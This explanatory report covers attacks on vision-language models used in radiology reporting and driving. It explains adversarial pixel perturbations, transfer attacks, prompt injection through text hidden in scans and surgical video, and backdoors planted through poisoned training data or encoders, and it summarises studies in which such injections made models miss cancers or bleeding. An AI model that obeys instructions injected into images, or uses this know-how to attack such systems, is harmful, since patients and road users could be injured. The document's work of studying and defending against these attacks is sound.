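# Security Risks of Multimodal Language Models in Healthcare and Autonomous Vehicles

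## Models that read images, and how an attack on them can cause harm

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes images, video or sound as input as well as text. One type, the vision-language model (VLM), takes a picture and a written request and answers in writing. Radiology companies use VLMs to draft reports on X-rays and CT scans. A related type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and language into the movements of a car or robot. An attacker can target the images and text that enter such a system, its training data, or its permissions inside a hospital network or a vehicle. The attack may leak private information or, in the worst case, injure a patient or pedestrian.

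### From picture to answer

*Evaluating Vision Language Models* is a fair place to start for the basic design: *Evaluating Vision Language Models (VLMs) for Radiology* (2025) describes a vision encoder that extracts features from the image and a text decoder that combines them with the user's prompt to write an answer. In symbols:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The model takes an image I, such as a chest X-ray, and a prompt p, such as a question about whether a rib is broken. The image encoder, f_v, converts the pixels into vectors, lists of numbers that represent shapes and textures. The text component, f_t, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a numeric ID and looks up a vector for it. *Can Prompt Learning Benefit Radiology Report Generation?* (2023) treats report text the same way. The language model, f_l, then uses both sets of vectors to generate the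 answer y one token at a time.

The image vectors have to be mapped into the space that the language model uses for words. In the radiology model of *MiniGPT-Med* (2024), a small extra layer does this. Its developers trained that layer and the language model but left the image encoder unchanged. Reusing an encoder this way is common, but it creates a security risk. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that a ready-made encoder keeps its existing weaknesses, so an image that fools it elsewhere can also fool it in the new model. MiniGPT-Med and the driving model OmniDrive both take their image encoders from the EVA family and their language models from Meta's LLaMA 2 family, so a hospital and a carmaker could end up with related parts without either knowing it.

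Once the vectors reach f_l, nothing firmly separates the user's request from words that happen to appear in the picture. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends quotes the Basel radiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, who told a congress session that "instructions and data blur together". This allows prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model has to process so that it follows them instead of its user. An older, specialised image classifier is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it takes only a picture, with no prompt, and returns one of a fixed set of results, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Small, calculated changes to the pixels can still mislead it, for mathematical reasons that also apply to VLMs.

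### Where an attacker could get in

A CT scanner saves its images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical imaging, which puts a header of text fields before the pixels. The file goes to the hospital's image archive, and the hospital may then send it to an outside company whose model drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. The path is shorter in a car, where a camera films the road, an on-board model interprets the frame, and control software turns the model's output into steering and braking.

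| Step | Who could alter the data | Who could copy the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and image file | Staff, service technicians, malware on the workstation | The same people and programs |
| Hospital archive | Anyone with a valid or stolen account | Anyone with a valid or stolen account |
| Outside model provider | Its employees, an intruder, a supplier of training data | Its employees, subcontractors, an intruder |
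| Draft report and clinician | The reporting software's supplier, hospital staff | Anyone who receives the report |
| Road scene | Anyone who can put up a sign or take over a display | Anyone on the street |
| Camera and on-board model | A person with access to the car, a parts supplier, whoever controls software updates | The carmaker, if the car uploads recordings |
| Steering and brakes | A person with access to the car's internal network | The carmaker, if the car uploads its driving log |

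A report-drafting model receives more than the scan. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes software that also takes in earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports, each of which comes from different people and enters the hospital by a different route. At the session Behrends covered, Brendan Kelly, a radiology fellow at Great Ormond Street Hospital, said that an ordinary PDF can carry a prompt injection and that DICOM headers are a particular weak spot. Poisoning the training data is a slower attack but harder to fix. Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno explained at the same session that developers cannot simply remove poisoned records from a finished model and have to retrain and revalidate it.

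An attacker on the road has far less to work with. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) gives a good example of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can access. The paper assumes an attacker who wants the car to accelerate towards a pedestrian or steer at a barrier. He can print a poster for a bus shelter or take over a digital billboard, but he cannot touch the car's sensors or software. He does not know which model the car uses, but he can send pictures to similar models and study their answers, and he can use freely available ones to design his poster.

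Researchers call this a black-box attack because the attacker has no access to the model's internal values. In a white-box attack, the attacker has that access. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on one model and uses it on another. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies, all but 7 of which use images or video in some way. Thirty-six assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume something in between, and 9 mix several levels. More than half therefore deal with an outsider, which fits the roadside case better than the hospital, where a technician or supplier may have access rights that an outsider lacks.

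### Kinds of harm, and who is to blame

An attack can expose data, so that a scan, a name or a diagnosis reaches someone who should not have it. It can also cause wrong output, so that a report calls a diseased organ healthy or a car keeps its speed at an occupied crossing. Finally, it can delay or block output, a harm that gets less attention in work on AI but is familiar to hospitals. In 2021 an employee of the Irish health service clicked on a phishing email, and the ransomware that followed spread for weeks before it encrypted the service's systems. According to Kelly, it took a week to find the decryption key and months to get back to normal. No AI model was involved, but in a similar attack, a radiology department that relied on drafted reports would lose those as well.

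Some hospital software can also act on its own output, so an error can take effect before anyone reads it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, cites a survey of 250 security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations already run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The survey comes from Imprivata, which sells security products to hospitals, so the figure deserves some caution. An agent with broad access to records could change a password or a doctor's order, either because an intruder steered it or because it made a mistake.

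The cause of an incident matters as much as the harm. In a deliberate attack somebody wants the bad result, while in an accident nobody wants it and nobody has broken a rule. Careless use lies between the two, as when a doctor pastes a scan into a chatbot that the hospital never approved. One event can also have several causes. The Irish attackers were criminals, but they got in because somebody tired or hurried clicked. No attacker was involved in 2024 when a transcription agent at an Ontario hospital emailed notes on seven patients to everybody on an old meeting invitation. A count that combines such cases will overstate how often people attack these systems, even if it correctly measures how often data leaks.

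### What hospitals and carmakers actually use

Most authorised medical AI is still specialised. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and in June 2026 it found no generative ones among them. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,094 radiology devices out of 1,430. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, had earlier reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found no large language models.

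The June statement was out of date within about two weeks. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced FDA clearance on 25 June for what the company calls the first device with patient-facing language models. But UpDoc's product is a platform of agents tied to the patient record, so its clearance does not show that a VLM for reading scans has reached the US market.

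Those VLMs are still in use under research rules. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* states that the company's models, whose legal status is investigational, had drafted reports for nearly 8 million X-ray and CT exams by 22 October 2026, at more than 37,000 a day. The network of its parent company, Radiology Partners, reads over 55 million studies a year, so the drafts cover roughly a quarter of the daily volume. Radiologists review and sign every draft. The 100,000 reports a day in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* are a separate count of exams that radiologists report with the company's dictation software, whether or not a VLM processed the images.

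Competitors are at an earlier stage. Harrison.ai's drafting tool has no clearance. Aidoc (2026) announced an FDA breakthrough designation for a similar tool, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. SimonMed (2026), a large chain of imaging centres, has fully integrated an older type of AI system that moves likely fractures up the worklist, but its VLM for chest X-rays is still a research project.

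Public descriptions of several other products do not make clear whether a language model reads the images. DeepHealth's newly cleared chest X-ray detector uses a "foundation model", a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. However, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that locates suspected abnormalities and does not mention written answers. a2z Radiology AI has European certification for a product that lists 182 findings on CT and supports report drafting, but the company does not say what type of model produces the list. In *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), the company advertises language models as part of its platform but does not say which functions use them.

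Regulators have not yet filled the gap. In a July 2025 version of its device list, the FDA said the list was not comprehensive and promised only to "explore" ways of tagging products that contain foundation models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency raised the possibility of model developers voluntarily filing technical information with it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the files would be confidential, so a hospital's security team could not use them to learn what is inside a device, though FDA reviewers might.

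The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action model (VLA) on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Il Messaggero's *Xpeng presenta l'architettura Turing Physical AI e svela il robot umanoide IRON* reports that the first release outside China is expected in the first half of 2027. Volkswagen uses the same system in the ID.UNYX 08, an electric car for the Chinese market. Centrum.cz's *Volkswagen nechává digitální mozek aut pro Čínu dodávat Xpeng* describes the car's driving assistant as level 2, which means the driver must keep supervising, and notes that it navigates using only cameras. If a poster causes the assistant to misread the camera images, it has no radar or laser readings to check them against.

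XPENG (2026) also plans to start training its humanoid robot IRON as a shop assistant in early 2027, using the same technical foundation as its cars. "VLA" is the company's own label, and one manufacturer's disclosures do not establish what the rest of the industry uses, or what drones use. Fernandez and colleagues note that manufacturers typically do not disclose which model a vehicle runs.

### From an attempt to an injury

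For a deliberate attack to hurt someone, somebody has to try it, it has to work on the model, and then nobody and nothing may stop the result. As a formula:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(attack works, given an attempt) × P(nothing stops it, given that it works)

A hypothetical example shows how the terms interact. If one scan in ten million is attacked, 80% of attacks work, and radiologists overlook one manipulated draft in ten, then at 37,000 drafts a day about one patient is harmed every nine years. If one scan in ten thousand is attacked and the other numbers stay the same, more than a hundred patients are harmed each year. Laboratory tests can measure how often attacks work, but not how often scans are attacked.

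The terms also depend on each other. A sensible attacker picks the hospital with the weakest checks and the finding that a hurried radiologist is most likely to miss, so averages over ordinary errors may make the last term look better than it is. The last term means something different for exposed data, because later review can't undo the copying of a file, and only a barrier that stops the file from leaving will help.

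Attack success rate, the number that most experiments report, measures only the middle term. Researchers calculate it either as the share of attacked trials that end as the attacker wanted, or as the error rate under attack minus the error rate without one. If a model overlooks 30 of 100 tumours on clean scans and 70 of the same 100 on manipulated scans, the first method gives 70% and the second gives 40 percentage points. The results differ because models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In Mosaic's own evaluation, 8.8% of the VLM's chest X-ray drafts contained an error, compared with 17% of the original human reports.

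Fernandez and colleagues apply the share method to video frames, counting a frame as a success if the poster pushes the model's output towards the dangerous action. Their headline "transfer rate" is the success rate on a new model divided by the success rate on the model for which they designed the poster. A poster that works on 80% of frames with the original model and has a transfer rate of 0.8 works on 64% of frames with the new one. Neither number measures the share of journeys that end in a crash, since the car or its driver may brake during the frames on which the attack fails.

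## Why small image changes and written words can redirect a model

An attacker can change a model's answer by making pixel changes too small for people to notice or by adding legible text. The pixel changes work because the model adds up their many small effects, which together can be large enough to change the answer. The text works because the model doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from data.

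### Adding up tiny changes

The simplest image model to analyse is a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the w's are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. Suppose a high score s means "fracture". The model turns the score into a probability of fracture with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 50%.

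Now let an attacker change each value by at most e. To push the score down, he lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change moves the score in the same direction, by e times the size of the weight, so the total is:

shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the shift in a model's output grows with the number of pixels in an image, even when the limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same.

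A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and e is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A model that assigns a 95% probability to a fracture has a score of 2.94. The attack lowers the score to −2.96 and the probability to about 5%.

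Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The probability stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives poor protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for a network without that training.

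The result of the worked example depends on the weights chosen. With weights of 0.001, the same attack would lower the probability only from 95% to 91%. Real image models also aren't linear, although Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances because developers build them from parts that are easy to train. Their test of a truly linear model fits the formula well. The error rate of a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, but the images had only 784 pixels and the attack needed changes of a quarter of the full brightness range. On a much larger photograph, a change of 0.007 per value was enough to make GoogLeNet, a deep network, name the wrong object.

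The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calculates the change to each input value that turns a score s into −s as 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a score of 2.94 and weights that add up to 1,505, this gives 0.0039, or almost exactly 1/255. The book also requires that the correct answer stay the same. If an attacker alters an X-ray so much that it shows a fracture, a model that reports the fracture is correct.

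### Finding the change in a real network

To find which way to move each pixel, someone attacking a deep network uses the gradient, because no single list of weights gives those directions. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. It is accurate only close to the current image, so one large step may not have the predicted effect.

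Projected gradient descent gets around this with many small steps. The attacker computes the gradient and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack. If any pixel is now further from its original value than the limit allows, he pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Then he computes a new gradient from the altered image and repeats.

Jain and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a search. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and looks for changes that make the correct one less likely. A targeted attack aims for a particular answer, such as "no abnormality". With a VLM, the attacker can measure progress by the probability the model assigns to the chosen sentence. The attacker can also alter a small area of the picture without limiting how strongly it changes, which produces an adversarial patch, a visible printed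 pattern that misleads the model.

Such a search is a white-box attack, and Jain and colleagues treat white-box results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. If a hospital's supplier keeps its model private, outsiders should succeed less often, though how much less depends on whether they can obtain a similar model.

### Why an attack can work on another model

An outsider without access to a private model can still try a transfer attack, which uses images altered to fool a different model. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this often works on image classifiers. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, and the change to the image only has to point roughly in the right direction. They altered digits to fool a deep digit-reading network, then showed them to two simpler models. When a nearly linear model also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong digit as the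 deep network 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model did so 54.3% of the time, still far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong digits. Linear behaviour therefore seems to explain a good part of transfer, but not all of it.

VLMs complicated this account. Two research groups had found in 2024 that images designed to make one VLM break its safety rules had little or no effect on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered an explanation based on where the attack takes effect. Imagine two networks that give the same answer to every picture but arrange their internal vectors differently, as if one had rotated the other's coordinates. Any change to the pixels does equal damage to both. A change computed for the internal vectors of one network points in an arbitrary direction in the other, and the average size of its effect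 there, as a fraction of the original effect, is about:

√(2 / (πH))

H is the number of values in the internal vector. When H is 4,096, about 1.2% of the effect remains, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images act like internal changes in a VLM, because the small layer connecting the image encoder to the language model differs so much from one VLM to the next. This wording is slightly awkward, since the attacker still changes pixels, but their measurements support the main idea. No two of the VLMs they compared had similar image vectors after the connecting layer. They also fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model (trained it further on new data) into several versions, and attacks on the internal vectors transferred well between them. The versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, compared with less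 than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attackers may therefore be able to use a public model to develop attacks that work on a company's fine-tuned version of it.

Attacks on commercial models have since become much more effective, at least for a different goal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered one picture so that a model would describe another. They computed the changes on public image encoders and sent the altered pictures to commercial VLMs. The attack succeeded on 60% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues, because encoders trained on similar pictures may represent a dog in similar ways even if the models that use them respond differently to an image meant to switch off a safety rule.

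The percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under attack, judged whether each answer matched the target picture. When Zhao and colleagues instead counted an answer as a success only if it matched every keyword that people had chosen for the target, the rates fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

M-Attack, an older method, shows the same problem. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced it and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported only 22.4% for M-Attack on GPT-4o with a stricter success threshold of 0.8, and 6.4% at 0.9. The two papers may differ in other ways, but the drop from 22.4% to 6.4% comes from the threshold alone. On the newer GPT-5.4,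 the success rate at the 0.8 threshold was 2.1%.

The size of the image change also affects how well an attack works. Zhao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, sixteen times the step in the linear example. With a limit of 4 levels, every transfer attack they tried was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty of attacking commercial models to their larger differences from the models attackers use to compute the changes. Its method therefore combines several public models and varies the input during the computation.

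Reasoning before answering gave little protection. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images. In some cases, o3's output mentioned suspicious marks in the image but still described the attacker's target.

### When words in a picture become commands

A perturbation makes a model misread an image, but prompt injection can work even when the model reads the image correctly, including the sentence an attacker wrote in it.

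The weakness lies in how language models represent their input. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) notes that a conventional model gives a token the same starting vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document the model should only process. The word "delete" therefore starts out the same in a doctor's request and in a stranger's letter, and the model has to work out its role from the surrounding text. Earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues found no model that did this reliably. Developers often put markers around untrusted text or add a warning, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that these measures do not create a hard security boundary.

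Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and form entries separately, so that the database never runs an entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between commands and data. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and recommends limiting what a model can do after it has read untrusted material. In a hospital, for example, a model summarising a PDF from outside would not be able to change a prescription.

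Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's vectors and has to guess whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues use this and two further steps to conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

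The two groups clearly overlap in the starting vectors, because words like "the" and "write" occur in both. But Pant and colleagues only assume that the groups overlap in the deeper vectors, which also carry context and determine the answer, and this weakens their proof. The proof also does not cover systems that process instructions and data in separate encoders, or that leave permissions to a program outside the model. The formula does not give a success rate for attacks, because a model could misjudge the origin of a word without obeying it.

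A vision-language model processes images through a separate encoder, so it could in principle track which words came from an image. But it can't ignore all of those words. A self-driving car has to obey stop signs, and a model drafting an X-ray report has to use the marker that shows which side is left. The same network that reads the words must also determine which ones to act on.

Zverev and colleagues tested a remedy, and their results support the idea that shared vectors are part of the cause. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the starting vectors of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the model can distinguish data from instructions from the first layer. They compared it with ordinary models that had markers and a written explanation of which text was data. Neither group received special training against attacks. On one set of injections hidden in text, the average success rate fell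 from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on a harder set it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The tests used text-only models whose developers knew in advance which input was data, so the figures don't apply directly to a photograph of a road.

### What an attacker needs for each

For someone choosing between the two approaches, the practical differences are large.

| | Small pixel changes | Written words |
|---|---|---|
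| Skill | Programming and access to the target model or a similar one | Writing a plausible instruction, perhaps with some trial and error |
| Visibility | Hard to notice if the changes are small | Readable, unless the text is tiny, faint or hidden in a file |
| Likely effect of printing | Ink and camera alter the exact values | Letters stay legible |
| Likely effect of compression | Much of the fine pattern may disappear | Large letters survive, faint ones may not |
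| Likely effect of distance | Neighbouring pixels blur together | None until the camera can no longer resolve the letters |

The linear example shows roughly how quickly a perturbation weakens. Suppose printing and photographing a picture preserves the direction of the change in 75% of the values and reverses it in the rest. Half the shift then cancels out, and the model's probability of a fracture is near 50% instead of 5%. If only 60% of the values keep their direction of change, the probability is about 85%, and the model still gives the right answer. These figures come from a simplified model, and real losses depend on the printer, the camera and the attacker's preparation.

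A perturbation therefore suits an attacker who can alter an image file shortly before the model receives it, such as an intruder in a hospital archive. On a road, the attack has to pass through a camera lens, so large letters or a patch seem more likely to work. Jain and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues (2025) on visible patterns designed to keep working under physical conditions, though a passer-by could notice them.

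### Backdoors

An attacker who can alter the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the model learns from tampered examples. For example, the attacker might add a small mark to some chest X-rays and pair each with a report that says the lungs are clear. Training rewards whatever predicts the report, so the model learns to associate the mark with clear lungs. The model behaves normally on X-rays without the mark, so a hospital that tests it on ordinary scans will not detect the backdoor.

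The trigger can be a topic instead of a mark. Jain and colleagues review a study by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which the model misbehaves whenever it discusses a particular object or concept. Ordinary pictures can set it off, so nobody has to tamper with the input after training. Another study in the review, by Xu and colleagues (2024), used a small number of altered image and text pairs that looked normal to people. The resulting behaviour survived image compression and carried over to models with a different design.

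A backdoor requires someone in the model's supply chain to be malicious or compromised. It could be a person who contributes or labels training images, an employee with access to the training files, an outsider who publishes altered pictures where developers collect web data, or the developer of a reused component. Jain and colleagues cite Liu and Zhang (2025), who planted a backdoor in an image encoder and showed that it affected VLMs built on that encoder, even when their language models were unchanged. They also report backdoors in adapters, small add-ons that customise a finished model. A hospital could therefore receive a backdoored product from a supplier that didn't know a component it had downloaded was compromised.

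Researchers have studied backdoors less than altered inputs. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 11 deal with attacks during training. Others cover attacks meant to cause wrong answers (20), break safety rules (21) or take control of what the model does (14), with one study counted twice. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work and mostly leaves out privacy leaks, so these counts reflect what researchers have published and are weak evidence of which attacks are most likely.

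### From existence to delivery

Small changes can provably mislead a linear model if it has enough inputs and its weights are large enough relative to the score. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, though ordinary training does not encourage it to learn one. Training on attacked images pushes the network towards such a function, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input, can guarantee a stable result for some models up to a stated size of change. For prompt injection, there are theoretical reasons to doubt that a model with a single shared input stream can ever be perfectly safe, but they don't provide an estimate of how often an attack will work.

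This mathematics assumes the attacker can set every pixel to the value he wants when the model receives the image. In a clinic, he would first have to access the file between the scanner and the model, and his changes would have to survive any resizing or compression on the way. On a road, he would have to place his pattern or words where the camera captures them at a distance and angle the model can read, and early enough to affect the car's next move.

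## Tests of instructions hidden in medical images and video

Researchers have added misleading text to cancer scans, surgical video, pathology slides and skin photographs, and in each case VLMs became much less accurate. Most of these tests assume an attacker has already put the text into the image.

### Cancers that models reported as healthy

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used 18 images of cancers confirmed by tissue analysis, three each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic views of the digestive tract, and stained tissue under a microscope. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. For the attack, they added a sentence telling the model to name the organ but call it healthy. A physician read every answer and recorded whether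 the model had reported the lesion.

The researchers typed the sentence into the written prompt, placed it in the scan, or placed it in another image sent just before the scan. When they placed it in an image, they made the lettering easy to read, almost the same shade as the background, or tiny. They sent each request three times because the models' answers vary between attempts.

Only models that recognised the organ at least half the time stayed in the test. Claude 3 Opus recognised it 59% of the time, Reka Core 74%, GPT-4o 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%. Google's Gemini 1.5 was excluded because its safety rules blocked radiology images.

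| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 points |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 points |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 points |

The attack success rate here is the miss rate with injection minus the miss rate without it, although the published figure for Claude 3 Opus is two percentage points lower than this difference. The scoring slightly favoured the models. The physician counted an answer as harmless if the model wrote that it had ignored the disease as instructed, because a reader would notice the statement.

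GPT-4o's rise from 22% to 89% is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Each image was sent three times, but the repeats don't add patients. If each of the 18 images counts once, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way on the 22% and about 14 on the 89%. Comparisons between imaging types are even less reliable because each type had only three images. The average attack success rate ranged from 32 points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for microscope images, and the only statistically significant difference was between ultrasound and CT.

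Every image showed a cancer, so the test did not measure how often a model would report cancer on a healthy scan. A model that called everything cancer would have had a miss rate of zero. Each image was also a single slice, whereas a real CT exam has many slices and a tumour usually appears on several of them. The models were also poor at detecting lesions even without hidden instructions. Reka Core missed 41% of lesions that the researchers had chosen because they looked highly suspicious, which is too many for a hospital to rely on it.

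Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be someone who alters a scan before it reaches the hospital, for example on a disc from an outside radiology practice. They also mention a malicious browser extension that adds words to a doctor's prompt, which requires no access to the hospital. An attacker who can change the image file could instead swap in a healthy patient's scan, which would fool the radiologist as well as the model. A radiologist who opens a scan with hidden text still sees the tumour, so hidden text is most dangerous where people read the draft and barely look at the scan. However, hiding text takes no skill in editing medical images, and the attacker can reuse one sentence on any scan.

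### How small or faint the text can be

GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many lesions when the hidden instructions were in faint or tiny text as when they were in legible text. Faint text was less effective against the Claude models. The miss rate fell from 69% with legible text to 14% with faint text for Claude 3 Opus, and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of lesions with no injection, so its much lower rate with faint text probably reflects how much results vary in groups this small. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm than instructions in the scan or the prompt.

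The images in this test were unusually large, at 4,457 × 2,846 pixels, although the original scans measured only 500 to 1,000 pixels a side. Image size matters because many systems shrink an image before the model receives it, which may make small letters unreadable.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Coupled or Independent?*. They built an agent that judges whether a skin photograph shows cancer, and tested it on 344 photographs from 206 patients. The agent outlines the lesion, looks up the five most similar photographs in a reference collection, and passes what it finds to a VLM, which decides. The lookup uses an image encoder that accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels. In one example photograph with text across the lesion, the letters were 2.6 pixels high when the whole photograph was shrunk to fit, and 9.1 pixels high when it was first cropped to the lesion.

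The encoder began to respond to the meaning of the text when the letters were between 6 and 10 pixels high. A false label saying the lesion was harmless raised the share of harmless lesions among the five matches by 37 percentage points with cropping and by 10 points without it. The researchers also tried text of the same size, contrast and position but with no diagnostic content, and it did not bias the encoder towards a diagnosis. This control, which the cancer-scan test lacked, makes it unlikely that the false label worked merely by covering part of the lesion.

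Cropping had the opposite effect on text at the edge of the photograph, because it cut the text off. The two designs were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, so accuracy would give an engineer little reason to prefer either one, but the choice could still affect which attacks succeed.

### False readouts in surgical video

In video, an attacker can also choose how long the text stays on screen. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 clips of keyhole operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long. The eight tasks included finding a sponge, needle or specimen bag in the abdomen and detecting bleeding and polyps. The model also had to name the stage of a gallbladder operation, rate the surgeon's skill and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy clearly enough to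 cut safely.

Zhang and colleagues added a small box in the top right corner that looked like the status display of an automated detector and showed a false result. The model had to weigh this result against the picture. The box contained no command, unlike the sentence on the cancer scans. The researchers call this prompt injection too, which stretches the term, but the danger to a patient is the same.

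The table gives the share of correct answers across all tasks.

| Model | No attack | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip | False text in the written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% | 21% |

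Showing a box of false text on only the first frame of a video lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy by 31 percentage points, even though a 30-second clip at 25 frames a second has 750 frames. This is possibly because models often process only a sample of a video's frames, which would give a single marked frame far more weight than 1 in 750. Every model's accuracy fell further when the box stayed on screen longer. With the box on screen throughout, three of the four models scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question, because the false text pushed all their errors in one direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected, and its responses occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

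In the main test, every clip for the detection tasks contained the object, polyp or bleeding the model had to find. As with the cancer scans, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues partly fixed this in a further test of bleeding detection, which used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. They also tried two less conspicuous versions of the false text on the clips with bleeding. One resembled a routine equipment readout, such as gas flow, and the other was red lettering a fifth of the usual size.

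| Model | Bleeding, no attack | Bleeding, standard box | Bleeding, equipment readout | Bleeding, small red text | No bleeding, no attack | No bleeding, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% | 90% | 67% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% | 70% | 3% |

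The attack could make a model miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Qwen 2.5-VL almost always reported the false bleeding. If a surgical team relied on the model, a missed bleed could delay treatment, and a false alarm could interrupt the operation while the surgeon looked for the source.

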